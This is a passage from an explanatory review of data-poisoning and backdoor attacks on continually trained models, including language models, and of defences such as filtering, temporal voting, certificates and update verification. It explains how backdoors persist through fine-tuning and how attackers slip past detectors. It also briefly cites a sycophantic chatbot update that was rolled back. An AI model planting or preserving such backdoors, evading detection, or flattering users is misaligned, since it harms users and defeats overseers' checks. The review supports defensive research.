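| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Designed to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lasting version works because training on the backdoor and training on the sentiment task move the model in similar directions. Training on clean sentiment data can therefore reinforce the backdoor.

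The figures in the last column depend on what the user did to prevent forgetting. During the maths and programming stage, the researchers used replay, which mixes in examples from an earlier task, here clean sentiment data. For the larger Qwen model, they also tried plain fine-tuning and a method that freezes some parameters.

| Later training | Backdoor success | Sentiment accuracy | Programming accuracy |
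|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| With replay | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| With frozen parameters | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Without replay, the backdoor became a third less successful and the model lost some of its ability to judge sentiment. Replay preserved both, as did freezing, but freezing left the model almost unable to learn programming.

But replay didn't preserve every backdoor. Triggers optimised only for release faded even though the user replayed the same clean data. In the code-completion experiments by Sun and colleagues, the update method also mixed in old examples, and small doses of poison still wore off. The evidence that these methods preserve backdoors therefore comes mainly from an attack designed to last through updates, and the comparison of the three methods covers only one model. Replay could do more harm if the user had unknowingly stored poisoned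 examples, because the model would train on the poison again at each update. Cui and colleagues didn't measure this because they replayed only clean data.

### Poisoning one task when the old data are gone

An operator who deletes old data to save space or protect privacy can't later retrain on it with a better method, the way the facial recognition companies could. Some continual learning methods work without old data by limiting how much the model changes when it learns a new task.

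*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* tests how much one poisoned task can harm a continual learning model. The attacker is a data provider who supplies the images for that task. They never see the model or the data for other tasks, and they don't know when the operator will use their images. They only apply a standard distortion, such as blur, and leave the labels correct.

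The most damaging version in the main tests blurs all the images in half of a task's classes. If the task is to tell cats from dogs and only the cats are blurred, the model can succeed by detecting blur, so it learns less about the animals. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third. They measured accuracy on clean images after the model had learned all five.

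| How the model trained | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all the data together | 93.4% → 93.8% | 92.4% → 92.7% | 93.1% → 83.8% |
| One task at a time, no stored images | 62.3% → 43.8% | 63.9% → 50.2% | 60.5% → 46.0% |
| One task at a time, 2,000 stored images | 73.9% → 73.8% | 86.4% → 86.9% | 79.1% → 71.3% |

The arrows show the change from accuracy without poison to accuracy with it. When the model trained on everything together, only the poisoned task lost accuracy. Without stored images, the model also lost 18.5 percentage points on the tasks it had learned before and 13.7 on those it learned afterwards. Training on the two clean tasks that followed didn't undo the damage. A small store of clean images prevented the harm to other tasks, but the researchers consider it unrealistic to assume that every stored image is clean.

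The method in the second row, Learning without Forgetting, trains the updated model to give the same answers as the old one on the new images. Blurred images probably make those answers less useful for preserving old skills. When the researchers made this protection ten times stronger, the poison did more harm to earlier tasks, where the relative drop in accuracy grew from 3.1 to 7.1, and less harm to later tasks, where the drop shrank from 12.6 to 7.4.

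On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, blurring 80% of the images in half of the task's classes did much less harm than blurring all of them. Someone who contributes a few images to a large task therefore couldn't use the attack, but a company that supplies the whole task could. The company might also escape notice for a while, because if the operator sets aside part of the new data for testing, those images contain the same blur and the model's accuracy on them looks reasonable. The attack is also harder to defend against because the operator lacks old data.

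### Preparing a model for one damaging batch

Poison can also build up in the parameters without visible loss of accuracy. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on operators who monitor accuracy and stop training when it falls. The attacker sees the model's parameters and slightly alters a series of incoming batches. Accuracy stays within its normal range, but the model becomes sensitive to a particular later batch, and a single update on that batch then damages the model.

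To a first approximation, an update on a batch changes the model's loss on clean test images by

−β·(g_test · g_batch)

where β is the learning rate and the two g's are the gradients on the test images and on the batch. In normal training the gradients point in broadly similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker uses the preparation phase to bring the model to a point where they oppose each other. An update on the final batch then raises the loss. Even a clean batch can do this, because the poison is already in the parameters.

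Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 in both online and federated learning. The attacker altered images in online learning and model updates in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send in their updates.

| Setting | Attack | Accuracy before the final batch | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Poisoned batch without preparation | 83.4% | 80.5% |
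| Online | Preparation, then a poisoned batch | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Federated | Poisoned batch without preparation | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Federated | Preparation, then a clean batch | 82.1% | 27.7% |

The paper's headline result, the collapse in accuracy to 27.7%, came from changing the model's updates, which gives an attacker far more direct control than changing the data behind them. With images alone, the strongest attack lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in one step, after the attacker had altered every image during the preparation. When the attacker altered only 10% of each batch, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points.

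*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) identifies the attacker's interaction with training as the main difference from ordinary attacks on accuracy. But the table compares the attack with a single poisoned batch, so it doesn't separate the value of observation from the value of repeated access. The final batch also came immediately after the preparation. If clean batches arrived in between, the model might lose some of its sensitivity, but the tests don't show how quickly.

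## Defences and guarantees for models that keep training

An operator who keeps updating a model can filter new examples before training on them. In 2019, Wang and colleagues studied when such filters stop an attacker from steering a linear classifier that learns from a stream of examples. The attacker wants to move the classifier's weights to a chosen target θ* and can insert up to K examples anywhere in the stream, as long as the filter accepts them.

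The classifier uses logistic regression, so training on an input x with label y (+1 or −1) always moves the weights in the direction of y·x. A filter works by limiting the directions in which accepted examples can move the weights.

Suppose each input is a single number, positive examples average +2, negative ones average −2, and the classifier's one weight starts at zero. If the filter accepts only examples within 1 unit of their class average, the label times the input (y·x) is always between 1 and 3. Every update then raises the weight, so no number of examples can make it negative. If the filter accepts anything within 3 units, the attacker can submit −1 with a positive label, which lowers the weight.

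Wang and colleagues call a defence "hard" when no amount of accepted poison can take the model to the target, and "easy" when a simple attack gets there fast. In the easy case, K only has to grow with the logarithm of the required precision, so getting ten times closer to the target takes a fixed number of extra examples. They analysed four defences:

- **Norm filter.** It rejects inputs that are too large. This is always easy for the attacker, who can send small inputs in any direction with either label.
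- **Labelling oracle.** The attacker supplies only the input, and someone else labels it. This can be easy or hard, depending on whether correctly labelled inputs can push towards the target.
- **Distance to centroid.** It rejects examples too far from the average of their class.
- **Slab.** It also measures distance from the class average, but only along the line that joins the two averages. It accepts an example if |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages and τ is the threshold.

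The last two filters need class averages computed from clean data that the attacker can't tamper with. These averages then stay fixed, whereas the centre of the web-server detector described earlier moved with the traffic it accepted.

The impossibility results hold for any sequence of accepted examples, so they cover clairvoyant and adaptive attackers with unlimited poison. But they only rule out reaching one particular set of weights, and an attacker might do a lot of harm without reaching it.

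### What filtering costs the learner

A strict filter also rejects clean examples. Wang and colleagues use two invented tasks to show that whether this matters depends on how quickly the model can learn from the examples that remain. Both tasks use a norm filter, and the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

In one task, the input is +1 or −1 and the label is its sign. A single clean example contains everything there is to learn, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The other task has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them, but a poisoned example can affect them all at once. With more than 99% probability, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

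Wang and colleagues then tested the filters on breast cancer records, two sets of small images and film reviews. In tests where only the final model mattered, Slab was in the hard regime even at settings that kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. They also tested an adaptive attacker that supplied 10% of the stream at random positions and recalculated the poison from the current model each time. Slab was again the most effective filter, and the norm filter was the least effective. Errors were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. The film reviews were the hardest to learn, and when the filter was weak, the attacker caused more errors on them than the number of poisoned examples it supplied.

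A filter can also use the model's own predictions. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) proposed rejecting any example whose label is very unlikely under the current model. In its experiment, an attack designed to make a handwritten-digit classifier confuse 6s and 9s raised the error rate between those digits from 12% to 25%. Rejecting examples whose label had a probability below 0.1 removed the effect completely.

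This is evidence that the filter works against a sustained attacker who does not adapt. Collinge and colleagues prepared the poison in advance on a simulated learner and did not redesign it to get past the filter. They expect the filter to force attackers into subtler, more persistent attacks. Because the current model sets the standard, a patient attacker could try to shift that standard gradually, as in the boiling frog attack. Raising the threshold would make this harder, but the model would also be slower to adjust to real changes in the data.

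### Voting among models from different months

Filters try to recognise poison. Wang and Feizi instead limit how many models an attack can reach, using the date on each piece of data. Their defence, temporal aggregation, works as follows:

1. At the end of each period, say a month, train one new model on the data from the last n months only.
2. Keep the k most recent models.
3. Let them vote on each prediction and return the most popular answer.

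An attack's earliness and duration limit how many votes it can change. An attack that began τ months before data collection ended can affect only the latest τ models. An attack that lasted τ months, at any time, can affect at most τ + n − 1 models, because each month's data go into n models.

Suppose 24 models, each trained on a different month of headlines, vote on a new headline. Twenty choose "politics" and four choose "world news". A seven-month attack could change at most seven votes, even if the attacker replaced every headline in those months, so "politics" would still win by at least 13 to 11. If each model had trained on three months of data, the same guarantee would cover only a five-month attack, because five months of poison would reach seven models.

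The operator has to train each model from a starting point that none of the recent data has influenced. If the operator warm-started each model from the previous month's model, poison from one month could affect every later vote. Retraining on the full history would also break the guarantee, because old poison would remain in every new training set.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017. The task was to sort each headline into one of 41 categories. They used the first 36 months only for training, then tested on each of the remaining 35 months with models trained only on earlier data. This gave 91,329 test headlines.

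A single model was right 54.1% of the time when trained on the latest month and 53.2% when trained on the latest 12 months. These are averages, and results differed widely between categories.

| Category | Trained on latest month | Trained on latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| World news | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |

Voting with 24 one-month models reduced accuracy only slightly overall. For a sizable share of headlines, the guarantee held against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months before the end of data collection, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Wang and Feizi calculated these figures from vote counts. They did not run any attacks, and didn't need to, because the guarantee assumes the worst about every affected model.

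The method also needs little extra computation. An operator who retrains monthly already trains one model a month and can reuse the old ones. Running 24 models for each prediction could take a lot of computation, but in this test they shared one language model, RoBERTa, which turned each headline into numbers, and differed only in a small final layer. The guarantee doesn't cover RoBERTa's own training data, where poison could affect all 24 votes.

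### Whether the voting guarantee covers attackers who adapt

Bose and colleagues object that the attacker in Wang and Feizi's work isn't dynamic, because it poisons an offline dataset in one shot, even though the poison is spread over time. They are right about the problem setup, since Wang and Feizi's definition compares one clean dataset with one poisoned dataset and doesn't specify what the attacker observes.

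The proof also covers adaptive attackers, because it shows that the prediction stays the same for every dataset that an attack within the time limit could produce. An attacker who watches each month's model and chooses the next month's poison accordingly still produces one of those datasets. Watching the models may help the attacker find the most harmful dataset, but the guarantee covers that one too. The same argument applies to an attacker who waits to see the votes before deciding which headline to target.

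This argument holds only if the attacker's actions don't change the clean data. That is plausible for news headlines but less so for a recommender, where a poisoned model changes what people see and therefore what they click. Training on those clicks could prolong the attack's influence for months after the attacker has stopped.

The guarantee also depends on trustworthy dates. It allows for an attacker who chooses when to post something, or who blocks a clean item and reposts it later, but not for one who can backdate poison. An attacker could do this by buying an expired web domain and replacing images that a dataset listed years ago, if the operator dates the images by when they were listed.

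An operator doesn't need to know whether the existing data are clean. Undoing a seven-month attack would change only seven months of data, so the same proof also covers past attacks. If the votes on a prediction are 20 to 4, no past attack of seven months or less can have changed that prediction.

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who poisons the data continuously. After 24 months, every voting model may have trained on poisoned data, however little the attacker added each month. Wang and Feizi note that the same voting scheme can also protect against poisoned samples when each model uses few periods of data, but again only if the total number of poisoned samples is limited.

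### A bound for an attacker who reacts

Bose and colleagues consider an attacker who can continue indefinitely and see everything the learner does. They limit how often poison arrives, through the fixed probability ε described earlier, rather than how long the attack lasts. All other data points come from a fixed clean distribution, and the attacker must choose the poison from an allowed set, such as all inputs below a certain size.

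Under these rules, the learner's next parameters depend only on its current parameters, the attacker's choice and chance, which makes the system a Markov process. The best attacker therefore needs only a fixed policy that chooses the poison based on the current parameters. Bose and colleagues measure the attack by its average harm over unlimited time.

Finding the best policy directly would mean comparing endless sequences of poison. They use a standard method that looks instead at how often the model visits each state in the long run. Let d be this distribution over the parameters θ, and ℓ(θ) the harm at θ. The attacker's problem becomes:

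choose d and a policy to maximise the average of ℓ(θ) over d, such that one more update leaves d unchanged

The constraint excludes distributions that no policy could sustain. For example, an attacker can't assume the model is always in its worst state if clean data would keep moving it out of that state. Both the goal and the constraint are linear in the joint probabilities of states and poison, so the problem is a linear programme. But parameters can take infinitely many values, so the programme has infinitely many unknowns.

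The dual problem avoids solving it. Pick any function λ that gives each state a score. In the long run, the average score can't keep changing, because the distribution of states stays the same. Adding the expected change in score to the harm at each step therefore leaves the average harm as it was. And an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so

average harm ≤ the maximum over θ and z of [ ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ]

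where z is the poison, θ′ the parameters after the next update and E the expected value. The maximum includes every state and every possible choice of poison, so the bound holds for any adaptive attacker within the rules. Any λ gives a valid bound, but a badly chosen one gives a useless bound, so the defender searches for the λ that makes it as low as possible.

### When adapting helps against an average

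The running average from earlier sections illustrates the bound. Suppose the true average is 0, the learning rate η is 0.1, and a tenth of the incoming numbers are poisoned. The attacker can set each poisoned number to any value from −10 to 10.

Suppose the attacker just wants the estimate to be as high as possible, so that ℓ(θ) = θ. The expected next estimate is (1 − η)θ + ηεz. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expression in the bound becomes

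θ + [(1 − η)θ + ηεz − θ] / η = εz

The estimate θ has cancelled out, and the largest possible value is 0.1 × 10 = 1. An attacker who always sends 10, without observing the learner, also achieves an average of exactly 1. Observing the learner gives no advantage here because the best poison is the same in every state.

Now suppose the attacker wants a large squared error, ℓ(θ) = θ², and doesn't care about its direction. If the estimate is −2, a poisoned 10 would move it to −0.8 and reduce the squared error from 4 to 0.64. A poisoned −10 would move it to −2.8 and raise the squared error to 7.84. The best poison depends on the estimate's sign, which the attacker can only know by watching the estimate.

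How much this helps depends on the noise in the clean data. The table gives the long-run average squared error for clean data with two different standard deviations. The adaptive figures are approximate, and the bound uses the best λ of the form aθ².

| Attacker | Clean standard deviation 10 | Clean standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Always sends 10 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Always pushes away from zero | 7.4 | 1.5 |
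| Bound for any adaptive attacker | 7.9 | 1.9 |

With noisy data, the estimate often crosses zero by chance, and the blind attacker's poison then corrects the learner's mistakes. The adaptive attacker does more than twice as much additional harm as the blind attacker with the same budget. With less noisy data, constant poison keeps the estimate near 1 and it seldom crosses zero, so an attacker gains almost nothing by watching the estimate.

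### Tests of the certificate

Bose and colleagues used their certificates to tune linear classifiers on images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned. They chose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, which penalises large weights, to keep both the ordinary loss and the certified harm low. They tuned and tested on different pairs of classes, for example tuning on 4s against 9s and three other digit pairs, then testing on 1s against 7s.

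Three attacks on the tuned classifiers all did less harm than the certificate allowed. Two used the model's current parameters to search for harmful inputs, and the third flipped labels. The harm from the worst possible attack therefore lies between the harm from the strongest of these three and the certificate's bound. Some of that gap comes from approximations that make the certificate easier to calculate.

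They did the same for a simple reward model, which predicts how people would score a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or correctness. The ratings came from HelpSteer, a public dataset. Poorly chosen learning rates and regularisation left the model much more vulnerable than well-chosen ones, both in the attacks and according to the certificates. The reward model was linear and used about 30 features taken from a fixed language model, so this doesn't show that the method would work when the language model is trained too.

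For estimating averages, Bose and colleagues propose adding random noise to each update, and report that this greatly reduced the error under attack in a 20-dimensional test. But an attacker who sees both the data and the parameters can work out the noise and choose the same poison as before, and the squared error then rises by the variance of the noise. So the noise can't weaken the best attacker in this setting, and the improvement may reflect the particular attacker simulated in the test.

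The certificate also doesn't cover some adaptive attackers. It assumes that poison arrives with a fixed probability, so the attacker chooses what to send but not when. This excludes a spammer who controls 1% of accounts and saves all their messages for one day. Nor does the certificate protect against an attacker who needs to get only one suitcase through security, because the average over years can be low even if one day is a disaster. It requires the distribution of clean data to stay the same, so it doesn't apply to most spam and malware detection.

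### What no continual learner can guarantee

Hu and Duan examine when a model that learns a sequence of tasks can still reach the right answer under attack. The learners they study fit each new task but are penalised for moving away from the previous model. They classify attacks by the number of tasks poisoned, the size of the disturbance and whether it has a consistent direction. A "shifted" attack pushes the data one way on average, while a "non-shifted" attack adds noise that averages to zero.

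| Tasks poisoned | Size of each disturbance | Direction | Can the learner guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all tasks | Any | Shifted | No |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Grows with the number of tasks | Non-shifted | No |
| A fixed number | Any | Either | Yes, with verification |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Grows more slowly than the number of tasks | Non-shifted | Yes |

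The proof of the first row uses a learner that estimates a single number. After each task, it sets

wₜ = c·wₜ₋₁ + (1 − c)·yₜ

where yₜ is the new task's value and c, which may change from task to task, is how much of the old estimate it keeps. If the true value is 10 and the attacker adds 2 to every task, the learner sees values around 12. A learner that pays enough attention to new tasks to correct a wrong starting point will settle on 12. One that resists the new data enough to avoid this may never correct a wrong starting point, even without an attack. From the data alone, nobody could tell this situation from a clean one in which the true value is 12.

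Hu and Duan let the attacker see the model and the current data, but this attack doesn't require seeing either, because the attacker adds the same amount each time and can choose it in advance. The proof also covers less than the table suggests. It assumes the attacker poisons every task, while "frequent" includes an attacker who poisons only a tenth of them. A learner that took the median of many tasks could resist a shift in a small minority of them.

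Noise without a shift normally averages out. With T tasks and noise of variance M in each, the best average has variance M/T. If M grows as fast as T, that variance never shrinks, which explains the second row.

When the noise grows more slowly, the learner can still converge, but the attacker can slow it down by putting all the noise in the directions where the model is most sensitive. Hu and Duan's defence strengthens the penalty in those directions until no single direction is best for the attacker. In a test on CIFAR-100 images where the attacker could add noise to all 100 tasks, learning was faster and more accurate with this defence than with a standard penalty.

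### Checking one update against the next

Detection is the appropriate defence against rare but large attacks. The obvious warning sign is an unusually large update, but this can occur either because the new task is poisoned or because a clean new task is repairing damage from an earlier one.

Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification separates these by combining two consecutive updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out. In the single-number example with a constant c, the combination is

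(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − c·(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂) = (1 − c)·(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

The right-hand side contains only the values of the last two tasks. Suppose c = 0.5, the estimate is 10, and the next four tasks have values of 10, 30, 10 and 10, where the 30 is poisoned. Without a defence, the estimate becomes 10, 20, 15 and then 12.5.

| Task value | Change in estimate | Verification score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +10 | 10 |
| 10 | −5 | 10 |
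| 10 | −2.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the estimate is still changing as it recovers, but the score is back to zero because the two latest tasks agree. For larger models, matrices replace c.

When the score is much higher than its recent average, the system restores the model from two tasks ago. It discards both tasks because a high score means that they disagree but doesn't identify the poisoned one. Assuming a linear model, Hu and Duan proved that with K poisoned tasks out of T, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to K²/T, so if K doubles, T must quadruple to keep the same bound. The proof covers an adaptive attacker who keeps each disturbance small enough to avoid detection, as long as K stays fixed while T grows.

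In their tests, the attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks made from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The system detected every attack, and on CIFAR-100 its accuracy stayed close to that of a model that was never attacked. Accuracy alone gave no clear sign of the CIFAR-100 attacks. But these attacks were easy to detect, because the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described each image and did not try to avoid the detector. The alarm also used a rule-of-thumb threshold (on CIFAR-10, 2.5 times the average of the last five scores) instead of the one from the proof.

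An attacker who knew the rule could raise the disturbance gradually across many tasks, so that neighbouring tasks always looked alike. Over enough tasks this becomes the frequent, shifted attack for which no guarantee exists. With this score, as with the drift detectors described earlier, a sudden genuine change also looks like an attack.

### Holding data back

A delay between collecting data and training on them helps only if the operator learns of problems with the data in the meantime. One proposal is to hold each Wikipedia snapshot for a day, which could catch many more bad edits because editors would have time to find and revert vandalism.

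Delaying the use of new training data slows an adaptive attacker, even if no one inspects the data. If an operator retrains weekly on mail that is four weeks old, a spammer waits about five weeks to see the effect of each batch. That allows about ten rounds of trial and error a year instead of 52. The spammer can partly compensate by testing several ideas at once, and a spammer who follows a fixed schedule loses only the first four weeks.

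Delaying training on new data leaves the model out of date. In the HuffPost data, models trained only on the latest month were far better at recognising world news, so a delay would probably reduce accuracy more for world news than for travel. Delays may also work well with temporal aggregation. Wang and Feizi suggest that forcing attackers to sustain an attack for longer would give detection methods more data.

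### Rolling back

Developers do roll back models, though the best-known case wasn't a response to poisoning. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 within days and restored an earlier version. It could do this because the problem was visible and the company knew which release had caused it.

With poisoning, the operator often knows neither. In the accumulative attack described earlier, the attacker prepares the model before accuracy falls, so restoring the version from just before the drop would bring back a model that is already prepared. Task-to-task verification avoids this problem only if it catches the poison within two tasks.

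Restoring a model's earlier parameters isn't enough to undo poisoning under full-history retraining, because the poisoned data are still in storage and the next update will train on them again. If the operator changes nothing else, an attacker can also reuse a method that worked before.

Keeping old versions takes space. Hu and Duan's method stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, or three trillion for a model with a million parameters. For CIFAR-10, they used an approximation that reduces this to a small multiple of p. Each rollback also throws away good data. Ten isolated poisoned tasks can make the operator lose ten clean ones as well, so an attacker who can't corrupt the model might still stop it from learning by deliberately triggering alarms. Temporal aggregation makes rollback easier. If each model has trained on a single month, an operator who discovers that March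 was poisoned can remove March's model from the vote and keep the others.

### Keeping trusted data

Collinge and colleagues show how an operator can use a small trusted dataset continuously instead of only before a release. They train two classifiers on the same stream, one with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other with 0.0001, and combine their predictions. The fast one follows changes in the data, while the slow one changes very little during a short attack. After each update, the system adjusts the weights towards whichever combination does better on 200 clean examples.

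Before the attack, the fast classifier had 92% of the weight, the most the system allowed. When 17% of the incoming data was poisoned, the fast classifier's share fell gradually to 8%, and the slow classifier limited the damage. The fast classifier regained its share after the attack. As in the test of the rejection rule, the attacker had prepared the poison in advance, so the test covers a sustained attacker who doesn't react. A long enough attack would move the slow classifier too.

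The method depends on those 200 examples being clean and current. If the data change but the trusted set does not, the system may favour the slow, outdated classifier when the fast one is right. Collinge and colleagues mention using the most recent training data instead, but an attacker could poison them. The same trade-off applies to the filters of Wang and colleagues, because their class averages also come from a clean starting set. Test images taken from the new data are no safer, as in the blurred-image attack on continual learning.

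Companies such as Cursor and GitHub test models before release, as described earlier. These tests can catch a general loss of quality, but they are much less likely to catch a backdoor, because a test set collected without the attacker's trigger won't activate it. An adaptive attacker who can estimate the test score can also keep it in the normal range, as in the preparation phase of the accumulative attack. Keeping the test data secret makes this harder, but doesn't prevent it if the attacker can collect similar data.
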